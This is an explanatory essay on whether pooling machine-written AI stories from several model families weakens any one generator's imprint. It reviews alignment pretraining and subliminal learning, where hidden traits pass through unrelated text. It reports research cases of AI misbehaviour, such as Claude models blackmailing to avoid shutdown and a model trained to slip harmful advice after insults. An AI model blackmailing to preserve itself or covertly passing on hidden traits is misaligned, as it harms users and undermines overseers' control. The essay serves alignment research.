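# Writing AI Stories with Several Model Families: Does Mixing Weaken Any One Model's Imprint?

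## Why would anyone use several models to write stories about AI?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. That text includes a lot of writing about artificial intelligence, from science fiction about machines that turn on their makers to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its supervisors. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from this writing how AI systems usually behave, and then behaves that way itself. They call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that departs from what a model's developers intend. If the effect is real, one remedy is to train the model on stories about AI systems that behave well.

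RogerDearnaley (2024) made an early case for stories about well-behaved AI in *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the role models have to be invented because a well-behaved AI would be far more selfless than people are, and no advanced AI of that kind exists yet. A later post, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, counts Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, among those who have taken up the suggestion.

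*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled test. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from scratch, varying only the writing about AI. They gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to a system seeking power or survival. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. When machine-written documents in which AI systems choose well were added, making up about 1% of the training text, the rate fell to 9%. On questions with no matching generated documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. Only some of the added documents were science fiction passages and film plots. The rest imitated research papers, news articles and textbooks, so the result concerns writing about AI in general.

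*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used fiction to train Claude. Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario where they faced shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think the scenario resembled the opening of a dramatic story, and the model continued it the way such stories tend to go. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI characters who live by them, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents lowered the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 more than the documents alone did, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

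Not every attempt has worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had released. The documents shifted the model's answers to the original two-choice questions. In more realistic tests, where the model chatted with users or carried out tasks, training on good AI behaviour gave no consistent advantage over training on bad. How much such documents help a commercial model is still unclear, but developers train on them, so it is worth asking what else models learn from them.

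Models write the stories because people could not write enough of them. Anthropic's 12,000 stories came to about 30 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents. More text also seems to help, since Kutasov and colleagues saw the blackmail rate keep falling as their set of documents grew to 350 million tokens. A developer can also give a model the full statement of principles, ask it for a draft, and have a second copy of the model check the draft against the principles and rewrite it.

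The stories can enter training at three points. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, when a network learns to predict text from the web and other large sources. *Midtraining* is a shorter stage on selected text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) places this stage between pretraining and the fine-tuning that teaches good conduct. *Fine-tuning* adapts the network with a much smaller set of examples, often conversations. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only at midtraining, roughly the last tenth of the run. That makes experiments cheaper, because a developer can try a new set of stories without retraining the network from scratch.

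### What a generator leaves behind

A *generator*, which many experimenters call the teacher, is a language model that writes training text for another model, the *student*. A *base model* is the pretrained network that a developer fine-tunes into a finished model. Two models share a base when they start from the same weights (adjustable numbers). A *model family* is the set of models that one developer builds on related base models. Qwen, Llama, GPT, Claude and Gemini are families. The *brief* is the developer's request to the generator, in this case for a story in which an AI system acts well and the reader can see why.

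Every brief leaves some details to the generator, such as names, the setting, the opponent and the ending, and the generator fills them in according to its own statistical habits. The generator's *imprint* is whatever the student picks up from it beyond what the developer meant the corpus to teach. Anthropic has evidently run into habits that could leave an imprint, since its instructions for generated documents ban seven names, including Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition.

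Names belong to the *visible imprint*, the part a reader could find in the text: wording, plots, kinds of character and the values the characters express. Plots matter more than names. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, from a one-line prompt that gave only a length and a nationality. Most of the stories share one plot. A protagonist lives in or returns to a small town or village, finds that it is losing touch with its traditions, and puts things right by organising a festival or similar event. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are titled "The Whispering Pines". The model added fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine and Israel, but romance is almost absent and serious conflict stays in the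 background. The best-known Norwegian folktales have nearly the opposite plot, in which the hero leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins the princess and never thinks of going back.

This finding rests on a reading of far fewer stories than were generated. Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for four nationalities and sampled many of the others. They leave open whether their own prompt helped to produce the plot, and the article had not yet passed peer review when it appeared. The stories were also not about AI, and they all came from one small model given a one-line prompt. Anthropic's method forces variety by having the model first list about a hundred types of document and then several thousand subtypes. That might eliminate a plot as uniform as the village festival, but a subtler default could remain. If a generator ends every quarrel in reconciliation, a model trained on ten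 thousand of its stories about honest machines may also learn that quarrels end that way, though nobody intended to teach it that.

Student models can absorb things that no character says aloud. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with 4,000 stories about people who help others with spreadsheets or personal troubles. The helpers gave good advice on both, and only their posture and gestures hinted that they disliked the spreadsheets. After fine-tuning on these stories, a model from the Kimi family chose spreadsheet tasks less often when choosing between the two kinds of work. The researchers deliberately planted the dislike throughout the set, so a generator's accidental habits may well have a weaker effect. But the experiment used narrative prose, which is rare in research on imprints.

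The *hidden imprint* is the part of a model's imprint that travels in statistical patterns with no readable connection to the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard demonstration in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A generator instructed to love owls continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard anything that is not a number. A student with the same base model, fine-tuned on those lists, often comes to favour owls too. This is called *subliminal learning*, and the patterns that carry the trait can be very simple. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in one small model, artificial lists that reproduced only how often each number occurred kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

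The owl experiment used lists of numbers, which are very different from stories, so it doesn't settle whether a story would carry a preference in the same way. If it did, an editor could still ban a name or reject the tenth story about a festival, but would have nothing to cut when the text never mentions owls.

### The proposal and its three assumptions

A developer can instead divide the work among several model families, giving each the same brief and training the student on all their stories together in the ordinary way. This is called *pooled training*. If each family has different quirks, training should reinforce the shared brief more than the quirks. Suppose four families write 3,000 stories each. The student then trains on 12,000 stories that follow the brief, but at most 3,000 that use a plot only one family favours. The reasoning is the same as for averaging readings from several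 instruments, where the common signal stays and the separate errors partly cancel. It would apply to hidden imprints as well as visible ones, and nobody would need to know the quirks in advance.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested a similar mix of models on a set of questions and requests that included a little creative writing. They fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either a single Llama model or four models of different families. The models trained on four sources wrote less predictable text and became better at predicting what humans write. The gain in variety was modest. On a measure where higher means less predictable, the smaller fine-tuned model scored 1.26 with one source and 1.38 with four, compared with 2.68 after training on human answers.

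This result is limited evidence about imprints for two reasons. The single source always came from the student's own family, so the benefit may come from using any model outside that family, and one such model might have worked as well as three. The scores also measure the breadth of a student's writing, not whether any one generator's habits had faded.

The proposal assumes that the model families have different quirks, that training on their pooled stories averages those quirks, and that the stories still do what the brief asks even though each family carries it out differently. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and testing them takes different kinds of experiment, so the evidence for each has to be examined separately.

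Different model families may share the same quirks. Rettberg and Wigers note that the American version of their standard plot closely resembles that of Hallmark television films, and they cite a newspaper's count in which the heroine returns to the small town where she grew up in 40% of 424 such films. They suspect that OpenAI's training data includes self-published romances with the same structure and summaries of these films. Other developers also train on very large collections of English-language web text. If the plot comes from such text, a second family may supply more of it, but testing this would require studying more than one model.

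The idea that training averages its data is a guess about how students learn, and one result with stories is evidence against the simplest version of it. *Story Imprinting* describes another experiment, which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. Only 100 of them showed a helpful character who, once insulted, slips harmful advice into friendly answers. The student then gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. It had learned a trait from fewer than 2% of the stories, and had also learned when to show it. But the other 5,900 stories contained no insults, so none of them contradicted the lesson. Quirks from different model families might contradict one another and cancel out, or they might just as easily appear in different situations, in which case a student could learn them all.

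A family's share of the stories may also be a poor guide to its influence. The same researchers found that a student takes more from characters who resemble its own assistant persona, so the family whose AI characters sound most like the student could influence it more than its quarter of the corpus suggests.

Two texts can both satisfy the brief, yet a model can learn much more from one than from the other. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on conversations in which the assistant always declined an unethical shortcut, and its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used conversations in which the assistant was also more likely to reason about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. These were chat transcripts, but stories leave the writer more freedom, and model families are likely to use that freedom differently. If one family reliably showed the right act but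 left out the reasons, a model would learn little from that family's share of the corpus.

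## How have story pipelines used more than one model?

Several projects have used more than one model to produce training text about well-behaved AI, though none gives weakening any one model's imprint as its reason. Some have each model write whole documents. Others take the outline from one model and the prose from another, or vary the prompt but not the model. The division of work matters because the model that writes the final text determines the wording, so that model's habits can reach the student model even when the plot came from elsewhere.

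### Whole documents from several models

Tice and colleagues built the largest mixed corpus for the experiment described above. The February 2026 revision of their paper lists six generators from five families: two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano, an Apriel model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models wrote about 11 billion tokens, with roughly equal numbers of documents about AI systems behaving badly and behaving well.

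An earlier version of the project used only GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which wrote about 1 billion tokens for about $500. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, to 0.7 for both. To make the documents more diverse, they also varied how much the models could reason before writing. The paper doesn't give each model's share of the text, so a single family could have written most of it.

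Every generator worked from the same prompt, which specified a form, such as a news article or a film summary, and described a situation, the action an AI system took and the action it rejected. The generator had to explain the choice in terms of the AI's "preferences and propensities". Claude Opus 4.5 had already written the situations and both actions, drawing on essays, blog posts and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Claude was not one of the generator families, but it had planned every document. If the actions Claude wrote reflect an odd standard of good conduct, the five generator families would repeat it, and adding a sixth would not correct this.

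The families sometimes disagree about good conduct. To check Claude's answers, the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.2 and told it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Less than 1% of the time, it made the choice Claude had labelled misaligned, but some of these cases are real disputes. In one, an AI system has instructions it must not reveal, and a user asks whether anything undisclosed is influencing its replies. Claude labelled being open about the instructions as aligned, while GPT-5.2 chose to keep them confidential. In another, an AI system could pass on safety-critical information only through an unauthorized channel. Claude chose sharing the information, and GPT-5.2 chose staying within the system's role. For any such scenario in the corpus, all the generators would have presented Claude's answer as the right one.

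The printed samples also look alike. A news article, a lecture and a textbook chapter each list the reasons for the AI's choice, and each list begins with a "safety-first" orientation or preference. All three also explain at length why the AI would not take the other action, as the prompt required. The samples aren't labeled by model, so one model may have written all three. But at least some of the similarity comes from the prompt, and adding more models wouldn't remove that part.

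None of the generators shared starting weights with the students. After the usual fine-tuning into an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the student trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the student trained without generated documents. Students trained on the documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. These results show that models can learn the intended behavior from a mixed corpus, but Tice and colleagues don't break any of them down by generator.

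They gave their students a personality test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on traits such as extraversion, agreeableness and narcissism. This was the closest the project came to looking for an imprint. Before fine-tuning, students trained on the generated documents scored much like the others on the five standard personality traits. The documents about good behaviour lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but fine-tuning removed most of the differences. A strong general personality left by the generators would probably have shown up here. The test would miss a favourite plot or turn of phrase, though, and without a student trained on one family's documents, we can't tell whether mixing families made any difference.

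GPT-5 Mini helped write both versions of the corpus, so the students in OpenAI's midtraining test were probably trained partly on text from their own model family. The same pipeline produced the documents about good and bad behaviour, so both kinds of student would have picked up much the same imprint, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Outlines from one source, prose from another

Pipelines can divide the work of writing a novel by stage. Aaron Silverbook, whose project Hyperstition AI makes fiction for training models, released 5,000 machine-written novels that retell public-domain plots. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil. Silverbook borrowed plots because he found that models writing fiction lose track of which storylines they have opened and when a story should end. He also thought that models tend to produce similar, bland plots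 when they do their own planning.

He asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT for about 2,000 of the outlines, each a beat-by-beat summary of a popular work from the last hundred years. Their summaries were often confused, so he took the other 3,000 outlines from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries from Wikipedia. For variety, he also had the models include three randomly chosen conventions from TVTropes, a website that catalogues storytelling devices.

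Three model families therefore contributed to the corpus, but we can infer little from that about its imprint. They supplied only two-fifths of the outlines, and those summarised existing books, so the models had little room to invent plots. Most of the variety in plot came from human authors. Borrowing human plots may be a better way to avoid the village festival than adding more families, because it replaces the model's default plot with somebody else's.

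Aaron does not name the model or models that wrote the novels' prose. If one model wrote all 5,000 novels, any hidden imprint would come mostly or entirely from that model, however many others had prepared outlines. A family that contributes only outlines can pass on its plot tendencies, but it writes none of the text that the student trains on. Anyone who describes a corpus as the work of several families should say which of them wrote the final text.

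Anthropic also divides the work by stage, using a second copy of the model as editor. The second copy can catch lapses from the principles, but it shares the first copy's habits and is unlikely to notice them. An editor from another model family might notice them, but with some loss of consistency.

### Varying the prompt

Hyperstition AI's second corpus gets its variety from a detailed prompt. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on the project, describes 40,000 short stories of about 10,000 words each, featuring benevolent beings that help people and never turn on them. The idea was to avoid AI's bad reputation in fiction by training a model on stories about a kind of being with no reputation, then telling the model that it is one.

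The beings needed a name with no existing associations. The first choice was an obscure symbol, until a reader pointed out that an online subculture already used it heavily. The published stories use a placeholder that other researchers can replace. Geodesic Research, the group behind the alignment pretraining experiments, planned to give the beings a new token that the student would never have seen in its earlier training.

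The published prompt is a template with slots. Each story gets three principles from a list of nearly sixty, along with an obstacle, the stakes, a historical setting, a literary form, a tone and a role for the being. The settings run from Old Kingdom Egypt to Lagos in the 2040s. There are 16 forms, including fables, letters and journal entries, and about 40 roles, from the protagonist to someone mentioned in passing. The team also added random words and a storytelling convention to each prompt.

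Changing the setting may add only limited variety, since Rettberg and Wigers's national stories mostly kept one plot while the scenery changed. The Hyperstition template should produce more varied stories because it also changes the obstacle, the stakes and the form. But how characters talk, how quarrels end and which details make a scene feel finished still depend on the generator. For example, a model might make a wise adviser speak the same way in Athens and in Edo.

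The template also gives every model the same plot. Each story must show a being making a choice that leads, by clear steps, to people flourishing. A student model may learn from these stories that honesty always leads to good outcomes, whether one model family wrote them or five. This matters for stories about AI because a system's honesty is most valuable when it requires a sacrifice. The template allows the beings to make real sacrifices, but the story must still end well.

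Other instructions conflict. One principle has the beings describe themselves accurately as artificial, but the general instructions ban any mention of AI and require the writer to keep the beings' nature ambiguous. Another principle has them avoid personal relationships, yet the roles include "loyal friend through changing times" and "friend of the family". The generator has to resolve these conflicts when the instructions appear in the same prompt. One model family might write friendly but distant helpers and another might ignore the principle about relationships, so the choice of generator here could change what the student learns about good character.

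The progress report describes a related problem. Principles against racism or existential risk tended to produce crude villains, because the obvious opponent is a bigot or somebody trying to end the world. This was avoided only some of the time. The report doesn't identify which model or models wrote the stories either, so readers can't tell whether the villains reflect one model's habits or what any model would write from such a prompt.

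### How the stories performed

Tice and colleagues tested both fiction corpora by training one student on 5,219 texts of the Huckleberry Finn kind (about 881 million tokens) and another on 28,872 stories about the invented beings (about 346 million tokens). They added the stories during midtraining, where each set made up 1% to 2% of the text, and then asked the students the same two-choice questions as before.

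Neither did nearly as well as the documents written around specific scenarios. The stories about invented beings produced a lower misalignment rate than ordinary training when the researchers told the student that it was one of those beings. *Special Persona Training* calls this result mildly positive, which may be generous. The researchers had removed most discussion of AI from the student's web text but not from the ordinary model's. That filtering alone had cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 31%, so some of the improvement may have come from it rather than from the stories.

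Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The scenario documents closely resembled the test questions. They were also almost entirely about what an AI system did and why, whereas a story also describes scenery and other characters. Their student model may also have been too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. The progress report similarly concludes that the stories needed more repetition to train a model well, even though they were already too repetitive for people to enjoy.

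The generators may have differed too. Tice and colleagues name the models that wrote the scenario documents, but not the ones that wrote the stories. They say it would be useful to have stories about the invented beings from the same source as the other documents. Because the genre, the instructions and possibly the generators all changed at once, the result is weak evidence about any one of them. It also conflicts with Anthropic's better results from adding stories. Anthropic was training a much more capable model, so the results from Tice and colleagues' smaller models are poor evidence that fiction doesn't work.

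### The missing comparison

None of these projects compared one generator with several while keeping the instructions and the amount of text the same. Schaffelder and Gatt came closest, but they used little fiction and no single source from outside the student's family. The claim that mixing weakens a model's imprint is therefore untested for stories about AI.

The two versions of the alignment pretraining project offer a rough, unplanned comparison between using fewer and more generators. Both included a student trained on filtered web text and then, at midtraining, on about 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI. In the first version, two generators wrote the documents, and the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 35% of the time without any special instruction. In the revision, which lists six generators, Tice and colleagues report 20% for the corresponding student.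 But the rate for the model trained without generated documents also fell, from 46% to 35%, so something else in the training or testing must have changed. The revision's larger corpus also gave the researchers far more documents to draw on for each scenario. Even without these other differences, the comparison would only show that documents from six generators improved the student's behavior more than documents from two, not that any one generator left a weaker imprint.

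A proper test would have, say, five families each write the same number of tokens from the same instructions. A separate student would train on each family's stories, and a sixth would train on an equal mixture of the same total length. Before training, the researchers would need to list each family's quirks, such as a favourite ending or a habit of making the AI apologise, and then look for them in all six students. They would also have to check that the mixed student had learned the intended lesson as well as the others, because a weaker imprint might otherwise only mean that it had learned less of everything.

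All five single-family students are necessary. The mixed student would be expected to show less of Claude's usual ending than the student trained only on Claude's stories, because it trained on a fifth as many of them. Comparing it with all five students can show whether each quirk fades faster or more slowly than its share of the text. It can also show whether the mixed student has picked up a little of every family's quirks instead of a lot of one family's, which matters because a developer might reasonably prefer one known quirk to five faint ones.

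Such an experiment would be fairly cheap with small models. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one student from scratch at about $35,000, but they also got strong results by training a finished base model on only 1 billion more tokens, half of them generated, which cut misaligned choices to about 1% before fine-tuning. Scaled down from the full run, the extra training would cost less than $100 per student, and turning the student into an assistant would add a few hundred more. At the price of the first corpus, 500 million tokens from each of five families would cost about $1,250. Larger generators would cost more, and stories may need more text than scenario documents to have any effect, but neither is likely to make the experiment unaffordable.

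Telling a small imprint from chance is harder. Tice and colleagues trained only one student model for each condition, because repeating whole pretraining runs was too expensive. One was enough to detect a large drop in misaligned choices. But a generator's accidental habits would probably have much smaller effects, and two students can differ slightly only because they were trained on the same stories in a different order. Researchers would need to train several students on each corpus, and repeat the work with a larger model before a commercial developer could rely on the answer.

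## Does a hidden trait pass to a student from another family?

The experiment proposed above could detect a favourite ending, because researchers can describe an ending in advance and then look for it. A hidden imprint isn't visible in the text, so researchers plant a known trait in a generator, have it produce unrelated text, usually lists of numbers, and test whether a student trained on that text acquires the trait. These experiments suggest that hidden traits pass readily between models that share a base and barely at all between families, although the evidence on transfer between families is thinner.

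### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect and described it in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. They ran the original owl experiment, in which a student trains on filtered number lists from an owl-loving generator built on the same base model. They gave the generator its trait either by fine-tuning it or by using a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. The owl prompt tells the model that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should let this show in its answers.

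The student never received this prompt. Cloud and colleagues asked the trained student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings and counted how often it named the owl. Because fine-tuning on any list of numbers can shift a model's answers, they also trained a second student, the control, on numbers the same model generated without the owl prompt.

The first student named owls far more often than the control did. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the generator wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a favourite animal.

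The effect largely disappeared when the generator and the student had different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.1, whose owl-inspired numbers did not make a Qwen student prefer owls. The signal seems to depend on the particular network that produced it, because if the numbers spelled out "owl" in a code that any language model could read, Qwen should have picked it up too.

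### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start with identical weights. In the theorem, one small training step gives the generator a trait by changing its weights by an amount d. This slightly changes the generator's outputs on every kind of prompt, including prompts unrelated to the trait. The change in outputs is approximately Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student still has the old weights, so its outputs differ from the generator's by the same amount. When the student takes one ordinary training step to close this gap, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

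Multiplying the student's change by the generator's, weight by weight, and adding up the products shows whether the student has moved towards the trait. A positive total means the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Here the total is proportional to ‖Jd‖², which is a sum of squares and can't be negative. It is zero only if the trait did not affect the outputs the student is copying. So a small step towards the generator's outputs never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompts are about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces the result to the same condition, that two models with identical weights have the same J.

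A small network that classifies handwritten digits gives a cleaner demonstration than a language model. It has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs. Cloud and colleagues trained a generator on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the generator's three spare outputs. Although the student's training included no digit labels, it classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with about a tenth for guessing.

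The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that holds near the shared starting point. As the generator moves away from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but the student may eventually recover less of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the digit network through training with 100 random seeds and reports that the alignment outlasts the first step and helps cause the transfer.

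If the models have different weights, the argument fails in two places. The gap between their outputs now reflects all their differences, not just the trait. The student also responds according to its own J instead of the generator's, so the total is no longer a sum of squares and could be positive, negative or close to zero. If the networks differ in size, we can't pair up their weights to calculate the total. The theorem doesn't apply here, but the trait might still pass to the student, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

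### Tests between families

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran the number experiment in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They tried three animals and sampled 5,000 answers from each student. Feng and colleagues used far more data, fine-tuning a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million lists written by a cat-loving Qwen model.

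Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill, counting how often a letter occurs in a string of words. They fine-tuned a Qwen generator to do this, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. They removed anything about counting or spelling and trained two students on the rest, one with the same base model as the generator and one from the Nemotron family.

| Test | Generator → student | Trait | After training | Comparison rate |
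|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen → same Qwen | cat | 67.7% | 2.0% untrained |
| | OLMo → Qwen | cat | 1.2% | 2.0% untrained |
| | OLMo → Qwen | dog | 5.2% | 10.1% untrained |
| | OLMo → Qwen | tiger | 2.6% | 8.4% untrained |
| | Qwen → OLMo | cat | 1.7% | 1.5% untrained |
| | Qwen → OLMo | dog | 13.2% | 11.9% untrained |
| | Qwen → OLMo | tiger | 6.2% | 11.3% untrained |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen → same Qwen | cat | 57–80% | about 2% in Blank and colleagues' test |
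| | Qwen → Llama | cat | a few percent | 0 of 1,000 answers, untrained |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen → same Qwen | letter counting | 44.1% | 26.6% control, 27.3% untrained |
| | Qwen → Nemotron | letter counting | 9.5% | 9.3% control, 9.8% untrained |

The same-model figure for letter counting rises to 59.8% when both the generator and the student train only their attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another.

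Blank and colleagues conclude that nothing crossed between OLMo and Qwen. The cat results support this well, since the same Qwen model's preference for cats rose from 2% to 68% when it trained on its own numbers. The dog and tiger results are harder to interpret. Qwen's preference for both animals fell by about half or more after it trained on OLMo's numbers, probably because the training disturbed its answers in general. Because the comparison is with an untrained model rather than a control student, this fall could hide a small transfer. The one noticeable rise, for dogs in OLMo, is borderline even before allowing for variation between training runs.

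Feng and colleagues' Llama student did change, but it gained much less than the Qwen student. The million-list experiment had only one training run per setting, though runs on 200,000 of the lists, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap. Feng and colleagues also cite an earlier report by Schrodi and colleagues of some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen. Blank and colleagues may have seen no transfer because they used less data. Their standard training set had 10,000 lists, a hundredth as many, and Feng and colleagues found that transfer within a model grows with the number of different examples. But the students in the two experiments also came from different families, so comparing the experiments can't separate the effect of the data from that of the student.

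The Nemotron result is the most relevant to stories because the training text was mostly ordinary prose. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on counting questions raised its accuracy to 80.9%. But without a test using unrelated text from a Nemotron generator, it's unclear whether the student failed because the generator came from another family or because Nemotron doesn't readily learn skills from unrelated text.

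### How much must two models share?

Sharing a developer is not enough for a hidden trait to pass from one model to another. Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the numbers from the 7-billion-parameter version with the preference for cats. The students' preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points from each model's starting rate. When the student was the same 7-billion-parameter model, the preference rose by 65.7 points. The different sizes share a name, a developer and presumably much of their training data, but each has its own weights.

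For traits carried in numbers, then, model family is the wrong way to judge the risk. A larger Qwen model may be almost as safe as another company's model for generating a small Qwen student's training data. A model sold under another name could be risky if its developer had fine-tuned it from the student's own base model. OpenAI's midtraining test probably used some text generated by models in the student's own family, but this evidence suggests that a strong hidden imprint would also require shared weights.

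*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* narrows the comparison to models that differ in only one or two respects. Most belong to Pythia, a set of small research models. Some pairs started pretraining with the same random weights but trained on the same text in a different order. Others started with different random weights and trained on the text in the same order. By the end of pretraining, even the pairs that started with the same weights had different ones, so Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

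The researchers trained students under many settings and counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the typical gain among the successes.

| Generator and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
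| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 runs succeeded, and more than 229 would be rare if nothing were passing. Shared weights therefore make transfer much stronger, but some transfer is possible without them. In one set of OLMo models whose pretraining text differed, 37% of runs succeeded whether or not the initial weights matched.

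These results conflict with the strictest explanations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the generator as something close to a random network. On this view, a preference scrambles the numbers in a way that only a student with the same internal structure can trace back, so the two models must share initial weights. That would also explain why shuffling the numbers largely destroys the effect in several chat models. But the frequency-only lists described earlier kept much of the effect in Pythia, though less in OLMo (between 5% and 36%), and another model could in principle respond to frequencies. Nobody has explained why a slight excess of certain numbers should lead two separately trained networks to the same animal.

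The effect may also be smaller in practice than it was in these small models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's language ability, and the medians exclude all unsuccessful runs. But the effect was occasionally large. One student gained 61 points from a generator with different initial weights and a different data order.

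The researchers also trained students on the generator's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of on finished text. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some that paired Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The probabilities can show directly that the generator now rates "bear" as more likely, even where no bear appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from what the smaller Pythia model taught the larger one, almost no transfer remained. A developer who trains on finished stories doesn't give the student these probabilities, so this result is less of a concern for stories.

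### When a model doesn't learn from its own numbers

Some models show little sign of subliminal learning even under ideal conditions. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the original experiment with Qwen and Gemma and added Mistral's Ministral-8B. Each student trained on 10,000 examples from a generator with the same weights as the student. The study also added actors and politicians to the list of preferences, and had the generators continue chess openings as well as number lists.

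Qwen was highly susceptible. After training on numbers from a Qwen generator prompted to favour Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma showed a weaker effect, and Ministral showed almost none for any kind of preference on either task. Even Qwen's results were inconsistent. When the generator was prompted to favour elephants, dogs or tigers, the student named that animal less often than the control did.

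This makes every failed test between families harder to interpret. If someone trained Ministral on Qwen's numbers and found no effect, the result would be weak evidence that the difference in family blocked the trait, because Ministral doesn't respond to its own numbers either. A failed test is convincing only if the student is known to acquire the same trait from a generator that shares its base. Blank and colleagues' Qwen student meets that condition for cats, but Dubiński and colleagues' Nemotron student hasn't been shown to meet it for letter counting.

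Ministral's result doesn't make it a safe generator either, because a model that seems unaffected by its own numbers might still influence another model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compared copies of the same network saved at different stages of pretraining, and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. One copy of Pythia had more influence on later copies than on itself. In the experiments with next-word probabilities, the smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

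Failures can also depend on the training settings. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for kangaroos didn't pass between copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Feng and colleagues got it to pass in both runs by tuning the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and using the smallest possible adapter, a set of added weights that is trained while the original weights stay fixed. With 25,800 lists from a generator that preferred cats, a student with such an adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by updating all its weights. With 500,000 lists, updating all the weights also produced a strong preference. Ministral, or a student from another family, might acquire a hidden trait under settings nobody has tried.

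The questions can miss an effect too, even when a test collects a few thousand one-word answers and gives a precise figure. Feng and colleagues report that many Qwen students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mention the planted animal when asked for a story or everyday advice. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw a similar problem in their animal tests, where only about half of their Qwen students' answers properly named an animal.

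### A direction inside the network

Blank and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of why transfer should be weak between families. As a language model reads, it represents the text at each point as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a subject or mood. Blank and colleagues argue that telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding a steering vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

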